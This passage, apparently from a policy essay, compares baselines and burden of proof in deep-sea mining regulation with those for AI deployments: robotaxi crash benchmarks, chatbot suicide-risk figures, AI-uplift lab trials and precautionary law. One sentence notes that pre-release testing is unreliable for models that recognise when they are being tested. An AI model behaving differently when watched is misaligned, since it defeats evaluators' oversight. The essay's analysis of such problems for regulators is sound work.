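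The same subtraction should give a result near zero for periods without mining. From May 2021 to September 2022, the changes at the test site and the controls differed by only about 1 animal per square metre. But from November 2020 to September 2022, the test site fell by 89 animals per square metre more than the controls did, a difference almost as large as the effect measured after the trial. The western control had only two cores in November 2020, which may explain much of this difference, but the sites may also have really diverged for a while. More cores from the same places would reduce the sampling error but would not account for real divergence, which requires more sites and more dates.

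The evidence still leaves little doubt that the machine did damage. About three-quarters of the animals lived in the top two centimetres of sediment, which the machine disturbs, and its tracks afterwards held far fewer animals than either control. The size of the loss is less certain, and a single percentage makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

The evidence about the effects of settled sediment is weaker. Four hundred metres from the tracks, where a thin layer of sediment from the trial had settled, the team found no significant change in density, although a few species had become more dominant and overall diversity was lower. They took only five cores there, and the counts varied widely. A rough calculation from the published spread suggests that the comparison could reliably detect only a fall in density of more than half. The result rules out a catastrophic loss at that distance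 two months after the trial, but density could still have fallen by a quarter.

Stewart and colleagues recommend at least five cores, and ideally ten, for each site and date. The standard deviation at the test site just before the trial was about 36 animals per square metre. By the rule of thumb, ten cores per group would detect a fall of about 27 per cent in a simple comparison and about 38 per cent in the full four-cell design. That is enough to detect the loss in the tracks, but a regulator worried about smaller losses over a wider area would need more cores. The team estimate that the contract area holds between 1,148 and 1,391 species of these animals, and that finding them all would take over 400 cores.

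The Metals Company funded the work, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Deep-Sea Mining Test in the Pacific Drastically Reduced Biodiversity and Animal Populations*. This funding would be more worrying if the scientists had not published their data or had found no harm.

### A track from 1979

Two months is too short to show whether the animals come back, so researchers have to rely on older tests. *Biological responses to disturbance from simulated deep-sea polymetallic nodule mining* (2017) combined results from 11 test or simulated mining disturbances, some of them at Pacific sites that were followed for as long as 26 years. Almost all the studies showed some recovery, often within a year for the smallest animals and for larger, mobile ones. But very few groups of animals had returned to baseline or control levels after two decades. Many of the older experiments took few samples and had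 no data from before the disturbance.

*Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track* (Jones, Arias and colleagues, 2025) extended the record to 44 years. In March 1979, the Ocean Minerals Company drove a nine-metre-wide mining machine across the Clarion-Clipperton sea floor for four days, disturbing about 0.4 square kilometres. The researchers surveyed the tracks with a robot submarine in 2023 and compared them with an undisturbed area about two kilometres away. They also had photographs of the area from 1978, before the test.

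The tracks looked almost the same as they had in 1979. Animals large enough to see in photographs numbered fewer than 0.1 per square metre where the machine had collected nodules, compared with 0.33 in the control area. Photographs from before the test show 0.28 per square metre, so a general decline across the region can't explain the low numbers in the tracks.

Smaller animals seemed to have done better, with nearly as many in the disturbed sediment as in the control area. However, the team could not tell exactly where some of their box cores had landed, so they counted every core within ten metres of the track as disturbed. Some of those cores probably came from ground that the machine had missed, which would make recovery look more complete than it was. No one had taken comparable cores before the test, either. Jones and colleagues also define recovery separately for each measurement.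 For example, the number of worms may return to normal while the mix of species does not.

### From a test track to a mine

A regulator cannot use either study to predict the effects of a commercial mine. Jones and colleagues estimate that one operation would mine roughly 400 square kilometres a year for 20 years. Each year's mining would cover about a thousand times the area disturbed in 1979.

Recovery in the old track may be a poor guide to recovery in a mine because a mine would be much larger. Researchers think that most animals in deep-sea sediment recolonise by moving in from the side. Undisturbed sea floor is close by in a track a few metres wide, but it could be kilometres away from the middle of a mined field. The 1979 machine also left many nodules behind, which suggests the test was milder than commercial mining would be. However, it moved on giant screws that cut deep furrows,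 whereas modern machines run on tracks that should dig less deeply.

The two tests also lasted only days or weeks, so they can't show what happens when mud settles on the same animals for years. And they can't show how many species a mine would drive to extinction. Many species in the zone appear to have ranges of no more than 200 kilometres, although a species that scientists have collected only once or twice may be more widespread than it looks. The ISA has set aside large protected areas that might shelter the same species. In a statement accompanying the collector study, the National Oceanography Centre (2025) said that scientists mostly have no idea what lives in these areas.

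More cores from the same test sites would not answer these questions. A regulator would have to extrapolate from small disturbances to a very large one, or require larger trials before granting a commercial permit.

### A checklist for adequacy

Whether a baseline is good enough depends on the conclusion it has to support. The collector study supports a conclusion about animals in the tracks much better than one about animals under the settled mud. A regulator should therefore first identify the conclusion it needs to draw, then ask five questions about the baseline. The right-hand column applies them to the collector study, which is among the best of its kind.

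| | Question | The 2022 collector study |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do the samples represent every habitat and type of animal that the activity could affect? | Partly. It covers animals in the sediment, but not those attached to nodules. |
| Duration | Do the surveys span the natural cycles that could hide or mimic harm? | No. Two years is shorter than many El Niño cycles. |
| Controls | Did researchers survey several similar, unaffected sites on the same dates? | Partly. Two of the four comparison sites were usable. |
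| Power | Could the study detect the smallest change on which the regulator would act? | Yes for a loss of a third in the tracks, but no for a loss of a quarter under the mud. |
| Open data | Can outside scientists repeat the analysis? | Yes. The data accompany the paper. |

Duration is the hardest of these to fix later, because a contractor can collect more cores but can't survey a year that has already passed. The ISA asks contractors for three years of long-term measurements, which *Evaluating the quality of environmental baselines for deep seabed mining* considers unlikely to be enough. The paper therefore recommends checking the data thoroughly at the reviews the ISA already holds every five years during exploration, while a contractor still has time to fill the gaps.

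## Working out what the baseline is for an AI deployment

A mining regulator at least knows where to sample, because the mine will be in a particular place. An AI system has no such site, so its regulator first has to decide what to compare it with. Each of the four plausible comparisons addresses a different question, and the regulator could reach opposite conclusions about the same system depending on which one it chose.

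### Four possible baselines

For the hospital triage system, the obvious comparison is with the nurses who do the job now. This is the human-performance baseline.

The regulator could instead measure how often the harm occurs among everyone who might suffer it, for example by counting deaths within a day of arrival at any emergency department in the region. This population baseline can reveal damage that a count of triage errors would miss, such as nurses losing the skill to step in when the software fails. But flu seasons, hospital closures and many other things also affect the number of deaths.

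If an AI system might help people do harm, the regulator needs to know how much harm they could do without it. A chatbot that explains how to break into a company's network adds little danger if a search engine finds the same explanation in a minute. The no-system baseline is the harm people can already do or suffer with existing tools. Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to that baseline.

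The pre-release baseline is the system's own behaviour before it went into use. Suppose the triage system missed one gravely ill patient in 200 during testing and misses one in 100 a year later. Something has changed, perhaps the patients or the software, and the regulator should find out what. But the comparison doesn't show whether one in 200 was acceptable, and it is unreliable for models that recognise when they are being tested.

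| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | Does the system do the job better than people do now? | People may do the job badly. |
| Population | Has the harm become more common? | Many other causes affect the total. |
| No-system | What does the system add to what people could already do or suffer? | "Without the system" can mean several things. |
| Pre-release | Has the system changed since its approval? | The original behaviour may not have been good enough. |

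A regulator who hasn't chosen a baseline in advance may end up with whichever comparison makes the applicant look best. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that this danger grows as data accumulate, because there are more ways to divide the data and so more chances of a good result. They recommend publishing the benchmark before a driverless fleet has covered many miles, along with the outcomes to be studied, the planned adjustments, and a calculation of when the results should become statistically meaningful. They all work for the robotaxi company Waymo, which their advice would constrain.

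### Why the raw crash figures misled

Researchers have worked out a human-performance baseline most fully for driverless cars. Even with the long run of police records, it took them years.

One difficulty is that human drivers and driverless car companies report different things. Drivers in most US states must tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those crashes. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers. Until the rules changed in June 2025, driverless car companies had to report almost any physical contact to the federal government. One company reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking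 lot.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS article, covers 372 reports of crashes on public roads involving Waymo cars with no human driver. The cars had driven about 50 million miles, so the crude rate is 7.4 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Simply comparing these two rates would suggest that Waymo's cars crashed almost twice as often as human drivers.

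A baseline can also easily be in the wrong unit. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles driven. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If the rate were compared with 1.9 instead, a fleet that drove exactly as well as people would look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

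*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how loose such comparisons can be. It compares 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, and rightly urges caution, because the incidents include near misses and software faults and come from several jurisdictions, while the mileage comes only from California. The same analysis found that the number of incidents rose slightly over time while the rate per mile fell. An observer without the mileage data would have seen only the rise, though neither trend was statistically significant.

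Finally, Waymo's cars and human drivers were using different roads. Waymo's early driverless service stayed off freeways, where people do much of their driving. Scanlon and colleagues also describe an analysis of San Francisco in which the areas used for early testing had lower human crash rates than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, Waymo's cars moved into denser districts, and the human crash rate for their routes rose to over 30 per cent above the county's. The baseline had changed even though people were driving no better or worse than before.

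### Rebuilding the human benchmark

*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023) dealt with part of the problem by using police reports to calculate human crash rates for the areas where driverless taxis operate. Later work weighted these benchmarks toward the districts where the taxis drive most.

Under-reporting is harder to adjust for because nobody has a record of the crashes that drivers didn't report. Waymo assumes, from a national estimate, that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police, and raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Teoh and colleagues adjust the driverless data instead. They read the descriptions of 736 driverless and supervised crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed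 the remaining cases until all three did.

The researchers judged that only 22 per cent of the crashes were, or might be, worth reporting. For Waymo's driverless cars this left 64 of the 372. The judgement is subjective, but the researchers could check it because some company reports mentioned police involvement. Reports did so for 68 per cent of the crashes classed as reportable, 42 per cent of the doubtful ones and 16 per cent of the rest. The classification therefore seems to reflect real differences between the crashes, and counting all the doubtful cases against Waymo probably makes its result look a little worse than it should.

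The main comparisons are below. The rates are crashed vehicles per million miles, excluding freeways.

| Source and outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60 to 75) |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68 to 89) |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (about 79 to 85) |
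| Waymo, serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (about 85 to 99) |

Teoh and colleagues' figures cover 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The intervals for Waymo's figures are rough calculations from its published counts. They leave out uncertainty in the human rate, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

### How much the Waymo result can bear

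Dropping the under-reporting correction altogether would shrink Waymo's reduction in injury crashes only from 82 to about 74 per cent. Geography has a much bigger effect on the benchmark. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The correction explains some of the gap. Most of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars work.

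The two sources' baselines differ fivefold, but both sources show Waymo's cars having far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. The reduction is 76 per cent by Teoh and colleagues' figures and 90 per cent by Waymo's. The effect is so large that the conclusion holds with either source. If Waymo's cars had been 15 per cent safer than people, the choice of benchmark could have decided whether they looked better or worse.

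Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. That is a benefit, but not a sign of better driving. Waymo therefore also counts crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, a measure that doesn't depend on whether its own car was occupied. These crashes were also 82 per cent rarer than the human benchmark. Insurance claims, which don't rely on police reports, also favour Waymo. A study of 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving recent models.

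The evidence is thinner for particular groups and for the worst outcomes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had slightly more reportable crashes with cyclists than human drivers did, but the finding rested on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62 per cent fewer to nearly four times as many. Waymo has since driven several times as many miles and now counts 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the human benchmark. A regulator especially concerned about cyclists would have had to wait for those extra miles.

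Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to judge deaths separately, as the company itself says. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be in about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo's counts imply that only three of the crashes in its comparison killed or seriously injured anyone, so at most three were fatal. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15 per cent of the time.

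Teoh and colleagues stress that a car that beats the average driver isn't necessarily safe, because that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Researchers have tried to estimate the crash rate of a sober, rested and attentive driver, which would be a tougher standard, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. The choice between the two standards depends on the purpose of the comparison, not on statistics. The average driver is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis are reducing injuries now, while the attentive driver fits better when a regulator is deciding what to require of a machine.

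A lower rate per mile also doesn't guarantee fewer total injuries across the population, since cheap robotaxi rides could increase traffic. At Waymo's current rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. That much extra driving seems unlikely, but the comparison with human drivers can't rule it out without data on how people's travel has changed.

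All of this applies only to Waymo. Federal rules make companies report crashes but not mileage, and no other company publishes enough mileage for a comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which it can do for every company that files reports. This method can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers. If rear-end collisions make up a larger share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the cars may be getting hit from behind more often, or they may be having fewer crashes of other kinds.

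### A harm with no usable baseline

Most possible harms from AI have no record comparable to police crash reports. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that a policy focused too narrowly on existing evidence will neglect problems that are hard to study. Harm from chatbots' conversations with people in distress is a good example.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is over a million people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates might change.

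The 0.15 per cent figure is alarming, and it is useful for deciding how much effort to put into the model's replies. But we can't tell from it whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk of suicide. The figure could be the same whether the chatbot makes some desperate people worse, persuades some to seek help, or is told things that people would otherwise have told a friend, or nobody.

Surveys offer only a crude population baseline. In the 2022 US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 1.5 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, ten times OpenAI's figure. This comparison is no better than the one between Waymo's reports and police records. OpenAI's figure covers users worldwide over a week, while the survey's covers American adults over a year, and people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell an interviewer. Dividing the survey figure by 52 would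 not give a comparable weekly figure, because someone may be in danger for one week or for many.

The better evidence would be actual deaths among users and among similar people who don't use the product. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 non-users die by suicide in a year, and that the regulator wants to be able to detect a rise to 12. For a rare event like this, the variance is almost the same as the probability, here an average of 11 in 100,000. The rule of thumb that gave the number of sediment cores then gives:

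n = 16 × 0.00011 / 0.00002² = 4.4 million people in each group

With groups that large, the regulator would expect about 440 deaths in one and 528 in the other.

OpenAI has many times more users than such a study would need. It would be hard to find 4.4 million comparable people who don't use ChatGPT or anything like it, and to link either group to death records without an unacceptable invasion of privacy. Users may also differ from non-users in age, income and loneliness, all of which could affect suicide rates more than the chatbot does.

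National statistics avoid the linking problem but make the effect look smaller. If a tenth of the population used a chatbot and it increased their risk by a fifth, the national rate would rise by only 2 per cent. The US suicide rate fell by about 5 per cent between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Ordinary changes of that size would easily hide the harm, and could as easily cause a false alarm.

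OpenAI did have a pre-release baseline. In an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. This is good evidence that the replies improved by OpenAI's standards, but it doesn't show that fewer people came to harm. A regulator would need a different baseline to judge that.

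### Measuring marginal risk with controlled trials

For some abilities, researchers can create an unexposed group instead of searching for one. They randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of this kind. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups and had them attempt a series of practical tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The tasks stood in for work that people could misuse to cause harm.

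About 5 per cent of the AI group (four people) completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet group (five people), so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices to complete the whole sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made the novices a bit less successful or more than twice as successful.

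The trial was too small to be conclusive. By the rule of thumb, groups of this size could reliably detect a rise in the completion rate from 7 per cent only if the new rate was above 20 per cent. The result therefore offers little reassurance to a regulator worried about a doubling.

An earlier trial, which Anthropic ran in 2025, had a different result. Small groups of people wrote plans for a hazardous biological task, and experts graded them. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, the company's report on that model, people with only the internet scored an average of 25 per cent and those with the model scored 63 per cent. These results don't necessarily conflict. A model can be much better at improving a written plan than at helping a beginner do the practical work, and the two trials used different models and participants. The practical trial tests something closer to the harm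 a regulator is concerned with, but it costs more and takes months. Raman and colleagues also argue that a model's capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. Even if a model greatly increases people's ability to do harm, the risk also depends on how many of them would want to use that ability and whether anyone would stop them.

Both trials used the internet as their no-system baseline. By 2025, that baseline could also have included competing models, including free models that nobody can withdraw. The marginal risk of a new release is usually smaller against this broader baseline, which is also arguably fairer to a single applicant, since refusing the permit would not remove the other models.

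Comparing each new AI model only with current alternatives allows risk to build up. Suppose that 10 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous task with a search engine, and that each of five successive models adds 3 percentage points. A regulator who compares each model with the one before will see five small increases and approve them all, although the success rate has risen to 25 per cent. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar error in 1995 as the "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so they failed to notice the total decline. To avoid this error, AI regulators need to compare each model with what was available at a fixed early date, as well as with current alternatives.

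### Where the seabed comparison holds and where it fails

The statistical lessons from deep-sea mining apply almost unchanged to AI deployments. The same formula gives the number of box cores or people to sample, and an average taken over the wrong area can mislead in either field. In both, the applicant holds much of the data. Waymo's mileage is available because Waymo chose to publish it, and a regulator assessing a mine depends on cores that the mining company paid for.

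An AI regulator is better off than a deep-sea mining regulator in several respects. A deployment can start small, so that a serious problem can come to light while few people are exposed. Waymo's cars, for example, drove about 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Operators can also withdraw most AI systems, whereas nobody can put nodules back on the sea floor. Finally, the AI regulator can sometimes use random assignment on a large scale. A software company could introduce a feature for a random half of its users in an afternoon, but a mining company can't randomly assign a thousand patches of the deep Pacific to be mined or spared, because each sample requires a ship.

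Each extra year of seabed surveys improves the baseline, because the nodules and worms being studied will still be there when mining starts. An AI system may no longer be in use by the time a study of it is finished. Teoh and colleagues' data ended in December 2024, and their results appeared in July 2026. In those 18 months, Waymo's total driverless mileage grew to more than five times the distance they had analysed, and its cars moved to newer software. Waymo pools all software versions in its published figures because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but a dangerous update could go unnoticed for a while because the figures would also include millions of safe miles driven on other versions.

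The problem is worse for language models, which developers replace every few months, so it makes sense to spend the most on baselines that don't depend on a particular model. Human crash rates remain useful through every version of the driving software, and so would a careful count of nurses' triage errors. But the pre-release baseline has to be redone for each version, and trials of marginal risk need repeating as models improve.

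People who don't use AI are also becoming scarcer. Most of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone is still untouched, but more than a billion people already use AI. Those who don't are increasingly unusual, so they make a poor control group. Even volunteers may be reluctant to do without it. In 2025 the evaluation group METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. Using early 2025 tools, they took 19 per cent longer with AI, though they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the new trial was likely to understate its effect.

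Finally, AI's effects spread through institutions, so people who never use a system may still be exposed to its effects. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs, employers will interview 10 of them, and a researcher gives half the applicants an AI system to write their letters. Seven of the AI users get interviews, and three of the others do. The trial correctly measured that the AI users did better, but there were still only 10 interviews, so their gain came entirely at the control group's expense. If the researcher then gave everyone AI, the advantage would disappear.

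When mud drifts onto a control site, seabed scientists move the site farther away. An AI regulator can sometimes do the equivalent by comparing whole hospitals, schools or towns instead of the individuals in them. This works when the AI's effects stay within one institution or town, but it leaves fewer units to compare. It won't work for changes in public trust or the national job market, because those affect every possible control group.

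## Deciding who must prove what, and how strongly

Without a suitable control group, the evidence may never settle whether an AI system does harm. The regulator must still grant or refuse the permit, and if the question remains unsettled, the side with the burden of proof loses. The standard of proof is how strong that side's evidence must be. In an English criminal trial, for example, the prosecution carries the burden, and the jury must be sure of guilt. In a civil claim, the claimant only has to show that their case is more likely true than not.

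American law used to treat medicines and industrial chemicals in opposite ways. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under a 1976 law on chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a substance already in use posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. Two years later an appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. If asbestos had been a new medicine, the same evidence would have kept it off the market, because its maker could not have shown that it was safe.

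### When the probability of harm is uncertain

Suppose that an AI deployment would bring a benefit worth 10 and might cause a loss worth 1,000, measured in the same units. If p is the probability of the loss, permission pays on average only when

1,000 × p < 10

so p has to be below 1 per cent. The break-even probability is the benefit divided by the possible loss.

Now suppose the evidence shows only that p is between 0 and 5 per cent. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the applicant has to prove that p is below 1 per cent, it can't, and the regulator refuses the permit. If the regulator has to prove that p is above 1 per cent, it can't do that either, and the deployment goes ahead.

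Modest testing often leaves a wide range of possible harm rates. After n independent trials without harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Sixty harmless trials therefore leave an upper limit of about 5 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent would take about 300. This calculation assumes that observers would recognise any harm. Without a baseline, some of the sixty trials may be counted as harmless only because nobody could tell whether harm had occurred.

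A burden of proof lets the regulator decide without first settling how likely each value of p is. A decision theorist might suggest averaging over the range instead, but the result depends on the probabilities assumed. If every value from 0 to 5 per cent is equally likely, the average is 2.5 per cent and the regulator should refuse the permit. If, as the applicant could argue, there is a 90 per cent chance that p is 0.2 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 4 per cent, the average is about 0.6 per cent and the regulator should grant the permit. The data don't show which assumption is right. With a burden of proof, legislators still have to choose where to put it, and that choice also favours one side.

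The break-even calculation also shows why an ordinary civil standard can be far too low. If an applicant had only to show that the loss was unlikely, it could win with a 49 per cent chance of losing 1,000 to gain 10. The probability of avoiding the loss has to be higher when the possible loss is larger:

| Possible loss compared with the benefit | Required probability that the loss will not happen |
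|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 100 times | 99% |
| 10,000 times | 99.99% |

The possible loss is smaller if the regulator can stop the deployment early. If it could detect the problem and withdraw the system after a tenth of the damage had occurred, the loss would fall from 1,000 to 100, and the required probability from 99 to 90 per cent. Without a baseline, the regulator may not notice the damage in time, so it shouldn't assume the smaller loss just because the system has an off switch.

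Scientists often put the burden of proof on one side without meaning to. In the usual statistical test, they assume that an activity has no effect and check whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The study of NORI's collector, for example, found no significant loss of animals under the settled mud but could not rule out a loss of a quarter. That result favours the company if critics have to prove harm, but counts against it if the company has to show that any loss was smaller than a quarter. The 2026 trial of novices doing laboratory tasks is ambiguous in the same way because its interval was so wide.

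### What the precautionary approach requires

Under the precautionary approach, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify failing to prevent serious harm. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and calls for cost-effective measures. This is a weak form of the principle because it doesn't assign a burden of proof, and a government could comply by ordering better monitoring.

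Stronger forms of the precautionary principle require the regulator to refuse permission until someone has shown that the activity is acceptable. The UN General Assembly's non-binding 1982 World Charter for Nature provides that activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature should not proceed where their potential harmful effects are not fully understood. Berman, Owley and Broad's *Using International Law to Protect Marine Biodiversity from Deep-Sea Mining* argues that existing international law already takes a strong form. On this reading, the law prohibits seabed mining unless science demonstrates that miners can adequately protect biodiversity and ocean health, so a moratorium is required until scientists know more.

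International courts have not gone that far. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from its Seabed Disputes Chamber, sets out the duties of states that sponsor mining companies. The Chamber held that the ISA's exploration regulations had made Principle 15 a binding duty, and that precaution was also part of a state's general duty of due diligence. A sponsoring state must take appropriate measures when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence of harm is insufficient. But a state can meet its duty of due diligence by acting carefully, without guaranteeing that no harm will occur.

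The Chamber also held that the required diligence is stricter for riskier activities. It thought it reasonable to treat exploration as riskier than prospecting, and mining as riskier than either. This resembles the sliding standard in the table above, but the Chamber gave no numbers.

Jaeckel (2017), in *The Implementation of the Precautionary Approach by the International Seabed Authority*, concludes that precaution does not require regulators to reverse the burden of proof, though they may do so where this is proportionate. One authority for this view is a 2010 International Court of Justice case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. Argentina argued that Uruguay should have to prove the mills harmless. The court disagreed, but expected Uruguay to provide the evidence it held.

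Lawmakers have reversed the burden of proof for some activities. One of Jaeckel's examples is mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected area of tidal flats off the Dutch coast. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that authorities could permit the fishing only if they were certain, beyond reasonable scientific doubt, that it would not harm the site's integrity. Without a baseline, few applicants could meet that standard for a new activity.

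The ISA's exploration rules take a middle position. The Legal and Technical Commission may recommend an application only if it is satisfied that the plan provides for effective protection of the marine environment. Jaeckel reads this as presuming harm without requiring applicants to prove that there is no risk. When she wrote, however, the ISA had not told the Commission how to respond to uncertainty or defined effective protection, and a burden of proof is of little use when the rules don't specify what the applicant must prove.

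### What counts as the harm

In March 2025, the International Seabed Authority (ISA) agreed to refer to "harmful effects" instead of "serious harm", a change that concerns what must be proved. The agreement covered one paragraph of the preamble to the draft mining rules, and delegates preferred the phrase because it matched Article 145 of the Convention (ISA, *Statement of the President on the work of the Council*, 2025). The phrase had already appeared, in brackets, in an earlier draft preamble (ISA, 2022).

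The term "serious harm" remains in the law. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–28 March 2025* (2025), one delegate explained that the Convention uses it only in specific circumstances, such as to trigger emergency orders. This makes some sense, because an applicant would have to deal with lesser harms before mining starts, while an emergency order against a working mine would need evidence of worse harm.

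Lowering the threshold of harm helps a project's opponents no matter who bears the burden of proof. Opponents who must prove harm can rely on smaller effects, while an applicant who must rule out harm needs much more data to rule out those smaller effects too. Similarly, an AI law that covers only catastrophes leaves developers with much less to prove than one that covers every significant harm.

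Delegations disagreed about the burden of proof at the Council's March 2026 meeting. A number of them wanted the mining rules to state that mining may begin only where scientific evidence demonstrates effective protection from harmful effects, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports. Others thought the proposed paragraph redundant because the obligations it listed were already in the Convention and elsewhere in the rules, and some wanted to put such conditions in a separate Council decision. The paragraph may well repeat existing duties, but by stating plainly who must demonstrate what, it would also make it harder for a future Council to approve a mine on inconclusive evidence.

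### Who holds the information

The best-known argument for putting the burden of proof on the party that creates the risk is in Judge Christopher Weeramantry's dissent at the International Court of Justice (1995). France was about to resume underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and New Zealand asked the Court to reopen a case it had brought in 1973. The majority refused because the earlier case had concerned tests in the atmosphere.

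Weeramantry observed that someone who complains of a threat to the environment may be unable to prove it, since the party causing the threat may hold most of the necessary information. New Zealand had supplied what material it could, but France had the actual data. In discussing radioactive waste in the sea, he wrote that those who call an activity safe must establish that it is, but only once a danger is shown to be within "the bounds of reasonable possibility". If the tests were as safe as France claimed, it could have met this burden with an environmental impact assessment.

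Much of this applies to AI. A developer knows how it trained its model, which tests the model failed and what users ask it to do, and outsiders usually don't. But the argument is weaker when nobody has measured the baseline than when one party is withholding data. France could have disclosed what it knew about its tests, but nobody knows how often the triage nurses miss gravely ill patients without the system. The hospitals could find out, at least before the system arrives, so it is fair to require them to. But a rule that made OpenAI prove ChatGPT's effect on suicide would require death records that the company doesn't have and perhaps shouldn't be allowed to collect.

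Jaeckel adds other considerations, including who proposes the activity, who benefits from it and who bears the environmental harm. These usually also support placing the burden of proof on the applicant, but for reasons of fairness that would apply even if the applicant knew no more than anyone else.

### A limit from trade law

Governments that restrict something as a precaution may have to justify themselves too. In the 1980s the European Community banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada later challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO panel put the burden of proof on Europe from the start, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding in 1998. It held that the challengers had to make an initial case that the ban broke the rules on food safety before Europe had to answer it.

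Europe lost anyway, because a food safety measure must have a rational relationship to a risk assessment, and Europe's general studies of hormones did not examine the specific risk from residues in meat. The Appellate Body refused to let the precautionary principle override this requirement. But it allowed governments to rely on a minority view among qualified and respected scientists, so Europe did not have to show that most experts agreed with it.

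Article 5.7 of the same agreement covers cases where there is too little evidence for a proper assessment. It lets a government adopt a provisional measure based on the information available, provided that the government seeks better information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. Prevost (2005) notes that the Appellate Body has found that this article embodies the precautionary principle. In a later dispute over Japanese restrictions on American apples, the Appellate Body distinguished insufficient evidence from mere uncertainty. Scientists had studied the relevant plant disease for many decades, so Japan could not use Article 5.7 just because some doubt remained.

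These rulings concern trade in food, animals and plants, and do not bind a regulator deciding on an AI permit. But Article 5.7 is a useful model. It lets a regulator act before there is a baseline, but not refuse indefinitely for lack of one without trying to fill the gap.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

People want a high standard of evidence for AI regulation for different reasons. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argues that policy should follow scientific understanding and that the risks used to justify "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard. Under this sliding standard, regulators need better evidence for an expensive or hard-to-reverse rule than for a modest one. The paper also calls for research on marginal risk and an advance plan for how policy should respond to different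 conditions.

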